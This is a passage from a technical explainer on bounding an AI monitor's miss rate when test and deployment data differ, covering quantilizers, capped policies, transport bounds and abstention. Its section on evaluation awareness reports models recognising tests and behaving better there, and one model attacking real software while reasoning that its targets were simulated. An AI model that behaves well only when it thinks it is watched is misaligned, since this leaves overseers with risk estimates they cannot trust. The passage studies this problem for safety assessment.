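Later papers repeated the concern. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), which replicated a method for learning sepsis treatment, notes that giving no drugs can score highly under the same evaluations used to justify learned policies. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains how withholding treatment from critical patients can look good. Doctors rarely withhold it, so the patients who died get weights close to zero and their deaths barely affect the estimate.

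Gottesman and colleagues recommended evaluating only policies similar to what doctors already do. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* applied this approach to low blood pressure, making recommendations only where doctors had used several treatments for similar patients. Its policies had an effective sample size (ESS) of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice and a few hundred or less for other recent attempts on the same data.

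### Quantilizers

A company can limit a new policy's risk before testing it by limiting how far the policy can move from the old one. *New paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) introduces the quantilizer, designed by the institute's Jessica Taylor. The quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as the distribution of actions a human might take, and ranks the actions by how useful they seem. It then picks at random from the best fraction f, in proportion to their base probabilities.

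If D(a) is the base probability of an action, the quantilizer takes it with probability D(a)/f if the action is in the best fraction and 0 if it is not. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ Σ [D(a)/f] · c(a) = (1/f) · expected cost under the base policy.

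If the base policy does unflagged harm in 0.1% of cases, a quantilizer with f = 10% does so in at most 1% of cases, and one with f = 1% in at most 10%. At f = 0.1%, the limit is 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The worst case is quite possible. If every harmful action is a shortcut that looks very useful, all of them will be in the top tenth, and the harm rate at f = 10% will be ten times the base policy's.

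The proof requires knowing only how often the base policy does harm, not which actions are harmful. If no action may become more than 1/f times as likely as under the base policy, quantilizing is also the most useful policy. It gives the highest-ranked actions the maximum probability allowed, in order, until the probabilities add up to one. However, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that if a policy takes even one action outside the base policy's support, its possible hidden losses have no limit.

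The same restriction makes quantilizers less capable. If humans would try an excellent plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with f = 10% will try it at most once in 100,000. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated goal differed from the real one. In one task, the stated goal rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system that maximised it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better on the real goal than maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task with f = 1%, which left about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations to learn from. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation.

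The guarantee weakens when a long-running agent quantilizes each step separately. With f = 50% at each of ten steps, some ten-step sequences become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely, and harm that depends on a particular sequence can increase by the same factor. Quantilizing over whole runs would keep the factor at 2, but it requires ranking complete plans. The guarantee also covers only harms. If ordinary actions have large hidden harms and equally large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may multiply the harms and lose the benefits. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has a guarantee.

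### Policy updates with a calibrated limit

A quantilizer's limit is often much too pessimistic, because it allows for the possibility that all the harm lies in the actions that become more likely. With labelled data from the old policy, the company can check how much of it does. Prinster and colleagues use such data to decide how far a new policy may move. They cap the new policy, π, at β times a safe policy, π₀, and rescale:

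capped policy ∝ min(π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x)).

A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. This table shows the effect of β = 2 on an agent with three possible actions:

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Capped policy | Unflagged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 70% | 20% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Edit a file | 29% | 50% | 69.4% | 0.1% |
| Delete a folder | 1% | 30% | 2.8% | 5% |
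| Overall risk | 0.08% | 1.55% | 0.21% | |

The capped agent edits files more often than either of the others but rarely deletes folders. If the safe policy never deleted folders, the capped one would never delete them either, whatever the value of β. Many training methods instead penalise the KL divergence between the old and new policies. A cap on the ratio also limits the KL divergence, but a rare and dangerous action could become thousands of times as likely while the KL divergence stays low.

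To choose β, Prinster and colleagues start with a small value and raise it step by step. At each step they estimate the capped policy's risk by reweighting the labelled cases and counting the next case as if it had the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. They stop before this estimate exceeds the company's tolerance, α. Counting the next case this way limits the weights even if the labelled cases contain no harm. With 10,000 labelled cases whose weights average 1 and a tolerance of 1%, no weight can exceed about 101.

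Choosing β and estimating the risk from the same data would normally make the result too optimistic. Prinster and colleagues prove that for losses between 0 and 1 and a tolerance below one half, the expected loss is at most

α + (1 − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. If α is 1% and β typically changes by 1%, the guaranteed risk is about 2%, so for low tolerances β has to be very stable. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute in practice, so the researchers approximate them.

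In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. Adding a cap kept the violation rate under control while the proposals improved. Moderate caps, which corresponded to tolerances above 60%, gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A second experiment, on choosing training data, used a tolerance of 20%. Both tolerances are far higher than the 0.52% that the company has been quoting for its monitor.

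Like the earlier conformal guarantees, this one holds on average over cases and calibration samples. It also assumes that the distribution of contexts stays the same and that the company already has a policy whose risk is within the tolerance. The chat assistant cannot serve as that policy for the coding agent because the assistant never runs commands, and a capped agent would therefore never run any either.

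## AI systems that can tell evaluation from deployment

In the earlier examples, only the analyst used the differences between calibration and deployment data. A coding agent built on a language model reads the same transcripts, so its behaviour can also depend on those differences. Suppose the company runs a new agent on 10,000 invented tasks in a sealed test environment to estimate how often the agent does harm that the monitor misses. If something in the transcripts shows that these are tests, the agent may behave better there than it will for customers. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness.

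Covariate shift can still hold, because releasing the agent does not change its parameters, so the same transcript leads to each behaviour with the same probability in testing and deployment. But if every test transcript contains some sign of testing and no customer's transcript does, the calibration distribution P and the deployment distribution Q do not overlap at all.

The company could drop the sign of testing from its description of each transcript, as it did with timestamps. The calibration and deployment descriptions would then overlap again, but the agent would still have read the sign. If the agent's behaviour depended on the sign, the estimated risk would be wrong.

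### Recognition and response

A simple model separates two questions: whether the agent recognises tests, and whether this changes what it does. Suppose the test tasks match customers' tasks in every other respect. Let h be the share of test runs that the agent takes for tests, and f the share of customers' runs that it wrongly takes for tests. Its risk is u in runs it takes for tests and v in runs it takes for real use. Then

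risk in testing = h·u + (1 − h)·v

risk in deployment = f·u + (1 − f)·v

and the second exceeds the first by (h − f)·(v − u).

With h = 90%, f = 20%, u = 0.1% and v = 3%, the risk is 0.39% in testing and 2.42% in deployment. The gap disappears if the agent cannot tell the two apart (h = f) or if it behaves the same way regardless (u = v). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the second property evaluation invariance.

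The test runs that the agent takes for real use are the most informative about deployment. The agent takes a fraction 1 − h of test runs and 1 − f of deployment runs for real use, so each of these test runs has a weight of (1 − f)/(1 − h), or 8 in this example. The risk in deployment is therefore at most 3.1%, which is 8 times the risk in testing. If h were 99.9%, the multiple would be 800 and the guarantee would be vacuous, because the bound would exceed 100%.

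Even the lower multiple assumes that h is the same for every kind of task. An average of 90% could also mean that the agent always recognises tests for nine in ten kinds of task. The tests would then provide no evidence about how it handles those kinds of task when it believes they are real.

### How well models recognise tests

The company cannot see whether the agent thinks a run is a test or deployment, so it has to estimate h and f. The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) applies this method to 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that the highest AUC among nine leading models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

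Li and colleagues assembled a newer collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, including whether its main purpose was to get a useful result or to evaluate the model. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that indicated a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

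These scores put a lower limit on how separable the two collections are. Choose the cut-off on a model's score that gives the largest difference, J, between the share of tests above it and the share of real transcripts above it. The AUC is then at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. TV is at least J, so

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

Ignoring sampling error, an AUC of 0.89 therefore implies a TV of at least 0.53, and an AUC of 0.95 implies a TV of at least 0.68. The true TV could be much higher, partly because the same model might do better with other questions. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model family could understate another's AUC by up to 0.08.

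They treat their own scores as an upper limit on how much a model would notice without a prompt. If a model cannot pick out tests when asked, it is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This reasoning assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. The question may also make a model more suspicious of every transcript. An equal rise in all the scores would not change the AUC, which depends only on their order, but suspicion might rise more for some transcripts than for others.

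### Whether topic explains the scores

A model could also score above chance without recognizing tests, by telling agent transcripts from chats. In Li and colleagues' collection, 44% of the real transcripts are of agents, compared with 24% of the tests. A rule that labels every agent transcript real and every chat a test would have an AUC of 0.60.

Judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts produced by each of the six, and every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none, and it could change which judge appeared most aware. The effect remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the judge.

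The lower limit on total variation (TV) distance holds whatever the reason for the separation between test and deployment runs. But the company can correct a difference in topic by matching test tasks to customers' tasks. It needs to know how well the agent tells a test from a real run of the same kind, and a score that mixes recognition with topic does not measure this.

The same problem affects attempts to detect evaluation awareness from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They averaged the differences in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. This gave one direction per layer for scoring new prompts. They then tried to separate 100 everyday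 conversations from 100 questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. Every model had a layer with an AUC above 0.7, but some layers did worse than chance.

Topic could explain much of this result. The original pairs differ in who is supposed to be talking, but benchmark questions also differ from everyday conversations in subject, length and style. A direction that responds to carefully constructed prose might score just as well. Heidari and colleagues report that random directions did worse, so not just any direction would work, but topic or style could still explain the result. A stronger test would use the same tasks twice, once from real users and once from evaluators.

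*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a more tightly controlled training pair. Both versions ask the model whether it is aware of being evaluated, and they differ only in whether the answer begins with A (yes) or B (no). A direction learned from such a pair cannot reflect a difference in topic, though it might reflect agreement with the question or the letter itself.

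Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the models' written output mentioned testing. On the MASK questions, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of it. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like, based on the models' internal activations, were not noticeably more likely to produce such mentions, and for most of the models the correlation was no stronger than with a random direction. Either the models rarely write down what they detect, or the probe detects something other than awareness of testing.

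### What developers and testers report

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on those tests. In 96% of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

This number is not an estimate of h, because a model can consider a possibility and reject it. Interpreting the number also requires the same figure for deployment. If the model raised the question in 96% of customers' runs too, its suspicion would not help it tell evaluation from deployment.

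*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned testing during safety tests and in ordinary traffic. The rates were about the same on most of the developer's tests. The exception was a set of attempts to talk Beam out of its safety rules, where it sometimes named the attempt. The developer adds that a model's silence about testing is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. The gap between recognizing a test and saying so can be large. In AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%).

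Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore also examines their internal workings. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice it made. Cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

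Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. In terms of the simple model above, Anthropic has reported evidence about recognition but has not estimated v − u, so readers cannot tell how far the audit's results apply to real use. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

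Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, found no flagrant misalignment in an early version of Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo did not think its results provided much evidence about alignment, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need access to models' internals. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

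### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model might recognise every test and still behave as it does in deployment. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, writing that it is prudent to "behave as if the consequences may be real".

The most direct evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add or remove a direction in a model's activations while it runs. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which steering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. For those models and tests, v was apparently greater than u, so ordinary test results would understate the risk.

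Steering does not reveal the size of the gap in deployment. Heidari and colleagues found that steering towards the "evaluator" side made models mention testing more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but this does not show that the models became more or less harmful. At some strengths, one model returned empty responses, so steering can also damage abilities unrelated to awareness. If a steered agent does more harm in a test environment than the unsteered agent, that is a warning, but the steered agent is not the system the company will release, so its failure rate does not estimate the risk under Q.

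Evaluation awareness may also make a model look riskier than it is in deployment. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning that treats a request as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of safety. In one open model, Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind. If the requests were harmful and real users prompted neither kind of reasoning, a test that the model took for a test of ability could overstate its risk. Suppressing all awareness at once would mix the two effects.

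A model's written comments about testing may be a poor predictor of either effect. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, one individual's study of about 32,000 responses from six models, found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than awareness of testing in the model's stated reasoning.

Progress in evaluations is hard to interpret without knowing how recognising an evaluation affects a model's behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real developer uninvolved in the test. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of evaluation explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

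The simple model shows why test results alone cannot settle such a dispute. In the earlier example, the risk was 0.39% in testing and 2.42% in deployment. Two different changes would each lower the testing risk to 0.13%. If better training reduces v from 3% to 0.39%, the deployment risk also falls, to 0.33%. If the agent instead gets better at recognising tests, and h rises from 90% to 99%, the deployment risk stays at 2.42%.

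UK AISI tested whether Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. Neither model attempted sabotage spontaneously, but UK AISI could not rule out that awareness of being evaluated had changed their behaviour.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so a belief that nothing was real cannot explain all of the attacks. Even where that belief does explain an attack, an agent that mistakes real people for simulated ones could make the same mistake with customers. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in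 tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### The safe-to-dangerous argument

More realistic tests can reduce awareness, as Anthropic found with its auditing tool Petri, but there may be a limit to how realistic a test can be. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* builds on an argument that runs as follows:

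1. Before release, nobody knows whether a new system is trustworthy, so a responsible test has to limit the harm it could do.
2. A useful deployment has to give the system some power to affect the world, and with it some power to do harm.
3. Some difference between testing and deployment therefore always remains.
4. To find out whether the system can detect this difference, the company would need to observe it in deployment, which is the step it wanted to justify.

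The fourth step applies to every measure described above. The company could build a mock deployment and check whether the agent mistakes it for a test, but the mock deployment would also have to be safe, so it would itself be a test. Probes have the same problem, because checking one requires the new agent's activations from real use. Transcripts from an earlier agent help only as far as the new agent resembles it.

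Runs that could cause serious harm have probability zero under P and make up some share of Q. This alone does not prove that the transcripts fail to overlap, because the input x contains only what the agent reads, and a sealed copy of a customer's files may look the same as the originals. Whether the transcripts differ is an empirical question. Overlap is hardest to maintain in long runs, because the agent reads more material that could reveal a difference.

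In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests remain informative only if their designers account for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. In the worst case, signs of real use act as the triggers in Srivastava's lower bound.

The models that researchers have measured are not nearly this good at telling evaluation from deployment. An AUC of 0.89 leaves many mistakes, and Mythos 5 was wrong about whether its targets were real. These mistakes are less reassuring about the next models, because the newest model in each commercial family had the highest AUC in Li and colleagues' study.

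### Human testers as an upper limit

*Bounding eval awareness* also proposes a partial solution for systems at roughly the level of a human expert. Trusted people, with help from AI tools, would work both in copies of the test environment and in settings with the same access and dangers as a real deployment. They would try to tell the two apart, and could train a classifier on their labelled transcripts. The untrusted system would take no actions. If the trusted people failed, that would be evidence by analogy that a system no more capable than they are would also fail.

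Unlike an ordinary classifier two-sample test, this could give an upper limit on how well the agent tells the two apart, provided that the testers and their classifier are at least as good at the task as the agent. That premise may be false, because language models can infer a surprising amount about where a text came from. The classifier captures some of this ability, but it is limited to what the human testers chose to explore, and a model might find more informative things to explore. The post identifies this as the proposal's main gap. It also warns that the experiments would be expensive, that the method does not extend to systems well beyond human experts, and that passing would not by itself rule out hidden aims.

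A tight bound can also require many judgements. If testers got exactly half of 270 judgements right, the 95% upper limit on their accuracy would be 55%. If the agent is no better than the testers, h − f is at most 10%, so the risk in deployment could still exceed the risk in testing by up to 10 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point would take about 108,000 judgements. The original 270 would be enough if the company also had evidence that recognition changes behaviour only slightly, for example that v − u is at most 5%.

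These limits also describe average runs. A commenter on the post points out that a widely used system may have a billion runs, and that a much smaller number of tests cannot show how unmistakably real the most distinctive runs will be. If 10,000 randomly chosen deployment runs included none that were unmistakably real, the rule of three would still allow up to 0.03% of all runs to be so, or 300,000 in a billion.

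## Safety claims that remain valid without overlap

The company can still make true statements about safety when no calibration chat resembles an agent run. It can limit a claim to cases like those it tested, report the full range of possible risks, or state an assumption that narrows that range. It can also withhold the monitor's verdict in some cases, or rely on a safeguard whose strength does not depend on a sample. Each option involves a tradeoff that the claim must state.

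### A claim about the tested population

The company can keep its original bound if it says which population the bound describes. The claim then needs only the original assumptions: independent draws, correct labels and an unchanged monitor. For example:

"For chats like those our customers had in March, we are 95% confident that the monitor misses harm in at most 0.52% of transcripts. We tested no agent runs."

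Without the last sentence, a reader who knows the company sells a coding agent may assume the bound covers that agent. If the transcripts came from a test environment, the claim should include that too, since an agent that recognises tests may behave differently elsewhere.

Separate bounds for each type of chat remain valid when the mix of types changes, provided the miss rate within each type stays the same. The monitor missed harm in 18 of 9,000 chats without code, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.30%, and in 22 of 1,000 chats with code, which gives about 3.1%. The larger bound therefore holds for any mix of the two. When the company started selling to programmers, the overall miss rate rose to 1.6%, which is above the pooled bound of 0.52% but below 3.1%.

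### A worst-case interval

Any deployment risk splits into two parts:

risk under Q = (1 − q) · (risk on supported cases) + q · (risk on unsupported cases).

The risk on unsupported cases could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Suppose 70% of transcripts are unsupported agent runs and the miss rate on the rest is at most 1%. The overall risk is then at most 0.3 × 1% + 70% = 70.3%, and it could be close to zero. Khan and colleagues start from the same kind of interval, known as Manski bounds, in their work on evaluating policies without overlap. These bounds require only that the loss on unsupported cases has a maximum. If the company measured harm in dollars with no upper limit, the risk would have no upper bound.

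The company might write: "Unflagged harm occurs in at most 70.3% of transcripts. Almost all of this bound comes from agent runs, for which we have no labels." Labelling more chats could reduce only the 0.3 percentage points that come from chats.

The company also has to estimate q. If 700 of 1,000 sampled transcripts are agent runs, the 97.5% upper bound on q is about 72.8%. If the 1% miss rate is also a 97.5% upper bound, both bounds hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence, and the overall bound is 73.1%.

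The company needs an explicit rule for counting unsupported cases, such as "the transcript contains an executed command". When it is unsure about a kind of case, it can count that kind as unsupported, which widens the interval but keeps it valid.

A worst-case interval is most useful when q, the share of deployment cases without calibration support, is tiny. If the company can tolerate a risk of 1% and the supported cases have a risk of at most 0.52%, it can accept entirely unknown risk in up to 0.48% of deployment cases.

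Knowing the direction of an effect may not help. Khan and colleagues discuss monotonicity assumptions, for example that an outcome never falls as a patient's risk score rises. The company might similarly assume that the miss rate never falls as the monitored system gets more autonomy. But because agent runs have more autonomy than chats, this assumption raises the lower end of the interval and leaves the upper end at 70.3%.

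### A claim conditional on smoothness

To lower the upper end, the company could assume that similar transcripts carry similar risks. Write r(x) for the average loss on input x and d(x, x′) for some measure of the distance between two inputs. The assumption is that

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs, so the risk changes by at most K per unit of distance. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz.

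Now match calibration cases with deployment cases, in any way that uses up both distributions. Within each pair, the deployment case's risk exceeds the calibration case's risk by at most K times the distance between them. Averaging over all pairs gives

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + K · W,

where W is the average distance within pairs. The best matching makes W as small as possible, and this minimum is the transport distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. It is how far the calibration cases would have to move, on average, to turn P into Q.

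Transport distance involves no density ratios, so it can stay finite even when the distributions don't overlap at all. For the two Gaussians, moving every point by D turns one into the other, so the transport distance W equals D. Doubling D doubles W but increases the sample size needed for weighting by a much larger factor.

Suppose the company rates transcripts by autonomy, with conversations at 0, chats with code at 1 and agent runs at 4. If all deployment transcripts are agent runs, W is 90% × 4 + 10% × 3 = 3.9. If the observed miss rates are exact, the rate rises by 2 percentage points from conversations to chats with code, so K must be at least 2 points. If K is 2 points, the risk on agent runs is at most 0.4% + 2% × 3.9 = 8.2%.

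The 8.2% bound depends heavily on the scale. If someone had rated agent runs 2 instead of 4, W would be 1.9 and the bound would be 4.2%. The claim therefore has to include the scale as well as K: "If the miss rate rises by at most 2 points per unit on our autonomy scale, where agent runs are rated 4, the monitor misses harm in at most 8.2% of agent runs."

Khan and colleagues apply smoothness to one case at a time. For an unsupported case x, they take every supported case x′, add K · d(x, x′) to its estimated risk, and keep the smallest result. Averaging these limits over the unsupported cases bounds their contribution to the total. If the risks on supported cases are exact, the result is never looser than the transport bound, because it uses the risk of each supported case and not just their average. In this example, the limit for an agent run is the smaller of 0.2% + 4K and 2.2% + 3K:

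| K (percentage points per unit) | Transport bound | Case-by-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 39.4% | 32.2% |
| 30 | 100% | 92.2% |

Other unlabelled agent runs never tighten the limit for a given run, because the distance from a chat to that run through another run is at least as great as the direct distance.

### Where K could come from

Labelled chats can show that K is too small, but not that it is large enough. For example, in an experiment with a standard yeast dataset, Khan and colleagues treated each of four classes as an action, rewarded correct choices, and removed actions that the logging policy would have taken less than 5% of the time. They then checked whether the model fitted to the supported cases stayed within each proposed K. With K = 2, it did so in only 11% of trials with 10,000 samples, but in every trial with up to 4,000, so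 an analyst with 4,000 samples would have had no warning that K was too small.

The value K = 5 passed in every trial. With 10,000 samples, the intervals it gave contained the true value, to within 0.01, 98.4% of the time. But this is a very weak assumption on this dataset, where all eight features run from 0 to 1. It allows two cases that differ by 0.2 in one feature to have expected rewards of 0 and 1.

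The bounds also converge slowly. Khan and colleagues prove that with d features, the typical error cannot in general shrink faster than n^(−1/(d + 2)). With eight features, halving the error can take about 1,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for the worst-case interval.

The smoothness assumption may also be false for harm. Changing one character in a command can change which folder it deletes, and the monitor's loss jumps to zero when its score crosses the flagging threshold. Smoothness is more plausible for averages over broad features, such as the number of commands and the permissions the agent has. The company then has to argue that the average miss rate changes gradually with those features.

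The company could estimate K from earlier product changes, if people labelled transcripts before and after them. If the miss rate never rose by more than 3 points per unit of distance in ten such changes, K = 3 would be a reasonable guess for an eleventh change of the same sort. The company can also work backwards from the risk it can tolerate. To claim a risk below 5% for agent runs, it would need K to be at most 1.2 points. The chats already show a change of 2 points per unit, so this assumption cannot support the claim.

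### Transport in estimation and conformal prediction

Xu and colleagues use transport to estimate an effect rather than to bound it. Their method moves each case from the source population to a matching position in the target population, then uses an outcome model to predict what would happen there. The estimate's variance contains no density ratio, so it can stay small when importance weighting fails.

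If the two populations have separate supports, however, the model has to extrapolate. A straight line through the two miss rates for chats would predict 8.2% for agent runs. The smoothness assumption with K = 2 also gives 8.2%, but as an upper limit rather than a best guess. Xu and colleagues also let the analyst move cases only part of the way from one population to the other. This requires less extrapolation, but the answer describes a population between the chats and the runs.

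For conformal prediction, the transport distance between calibration and deployment scores can limit the loss of coverage. Suppose this distance is 0.01, the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 90% coverage. At most 10% of scores can move by 0.1 or more, since otherwise the average movement would exceed 0.01. Another 10% of calibration scores lie less than 0.1 below the threshold and might cross it with a smaller movement. Coverage in deployment is therefore at least 70%, a loss of at most 20 points. The loss can be much larger than the average movement because coverage depends on which side of the threshold each score falls.

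Like the earlier bounds based on scores, this one needs either labelled agent runs or an assumption linking transcripts to outcomes.

### A claim with abstention

The company could instead let the monitor send difficult cases to a person. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (*Beyond Perturbations*, 2020) prove a guarantee for this arrangement that covers arbitrary deployment inputs, including inputs chosen by an adversary who knows the classifier. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled calibration cases and an equal number of unlabelled deployment cases.

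1. Choose a class of permitted classifiers and train one of them, h, on the labelled cases.
2. Search for another permitted classifier that agrees with h on every labelled case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment cases, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and search again.
4. Stop when there is none.

The proof assumes that some permitted classifier, f, labels every input correctly in both settings. Because f and h agree on all the labelled cases, f is always a candidate in step 2. If h's errors on accepted cases made up more than a share ε of the deployment sample, f would disagree with h on those cases and the search would continue. The search therefore stops only when these errors make up at most a share ε of the sample. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the sample, so there are fewer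 than 1/ε rounds.

For new cases from the same Q, the guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With n labelled and n unlabelled cases, and 95% confidence, accepted errors make up at most 2ε* of deployment and the algorithm rejects at most ε* of P, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(320)/n.

For a very simple class with d = 10, the error bound is 57% with 10,000 cases of each kind and 6.8% with a million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this slow improvement is unavoidable for some classes, because their worst-case total of errors and rejections shrinks no faster than √(d/n).

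The guarantee does not require overlap, but the limit on the share of deployment cases rejected is the rejection rate on P plus TV, which is vacuous under full separation. A flexible class usually contains classifiers that agree on every chat but disagree about agent runs, so Rejectron would reject most of the runs. It would accept runs only where the chats and the choice of class determine the answer, as with the flat cuts through two spheres described earlier. The limit is stronger where overlap is good. If the algorithm rejects 1% of P, rejected cases with weights of 7 or less make up at most 7% of deployment.

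A sound wording would be "If one of our permitted classifiers labels every chat and every agent run correctly, we accept a wrong verdict on at most 6.8% of transcripts. We may send every agent run to a person."

The assumption of a perfect classifier is demanding. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best permitted classifier is wrong 0.4% of the time in both settings, no method can guarantee that the error rate in deployment and the rejection rate on P are both below √(0.004/8), or about 2.2%, however much data it has.

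They also tested the idea on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then made half of the test set upper-case. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to reject without seeing unlabelled test data, rejected 46% of this set and made errors on 0.8% of what it accepted. Its error rate rose to 77% on a second test set, in which half of the images were slight variations on letters that the classifier had misread. A basic version of their approach trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejects those that look most like test images. It had low error on both sets and rejected few ordinary letters.

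Later methods use a test to accept or reject the whole deployment distribution. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) requires the classifier's deployment error to be low whenever the test accepts, and requires the test to accept when the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. One of its algorithms checks how many deployment inputs could be classified differently by permitted classifiers that do nearly as well on the training distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also requires the test to accept when TV is below a chosen tolerance. Under full separation TV is 1, so both definitions allow the test to always refuse to approve the monitor for agent runs.

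### How much the system has to answer

A system can meet almost any error limit by answering very few cases. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies a guarantee that at most a share α of the answered cases are wrong and that the system answers at least a share β of all deployment cases. The procedure either certifies both conditions or refuses to certify.

Suppose the company promises α = 5% and β = 80%, and 30% of deployment cases are unsupported. Only 70% are supported, so to answer 80% of cases, the monitor must answer unsupported cases amounting to at least 10% of deployment. If all of those answers are wrong, the error rate among answered cases is at least 10/80, or 12.5%, even if every other answer is right. By the two-world argument, the company cannot rule this out from its data.

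In general, the monitor has to answer unsupported cases amounting to at least β − (1 − q) of deployment. The promise can hold in the worst case only if

[β − (1 − q)]/β ≤ α, which rearranges to q ≤ 1 − (1 − α)β.

For α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, the limit is 1 − 0.76 = 24%. At that limit, the monitor answers all of the supported 76% of cases and another 4% that are unsupported, so unsupported cases make up 4/80 = 5% of its answers. Answering more than 80% would add more unsupported cases. Above the limit, a procedure that is valid with 95% confidence has to refuse at least 95% of the time, whatever its sample size.

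The 24% limit is achievable only if the monitor makes no mistakes on supported cases. If it is wrong on 1% of them, the limit falls to 23.2%. When 70% of deployment is unsupported, the company can promise to answer at most 0.3/0.95, or 31.6%, of transcripts at a 5% error rate, and under full separation it cannot promise to answer any.

Because the certificate only covers an average, at the 24% limit the monitor could be wrong on every agent run it answers and still satisfy it. A company that cares about agent runs in particular should send them all to a person and promise to answer 76% of transcripts.

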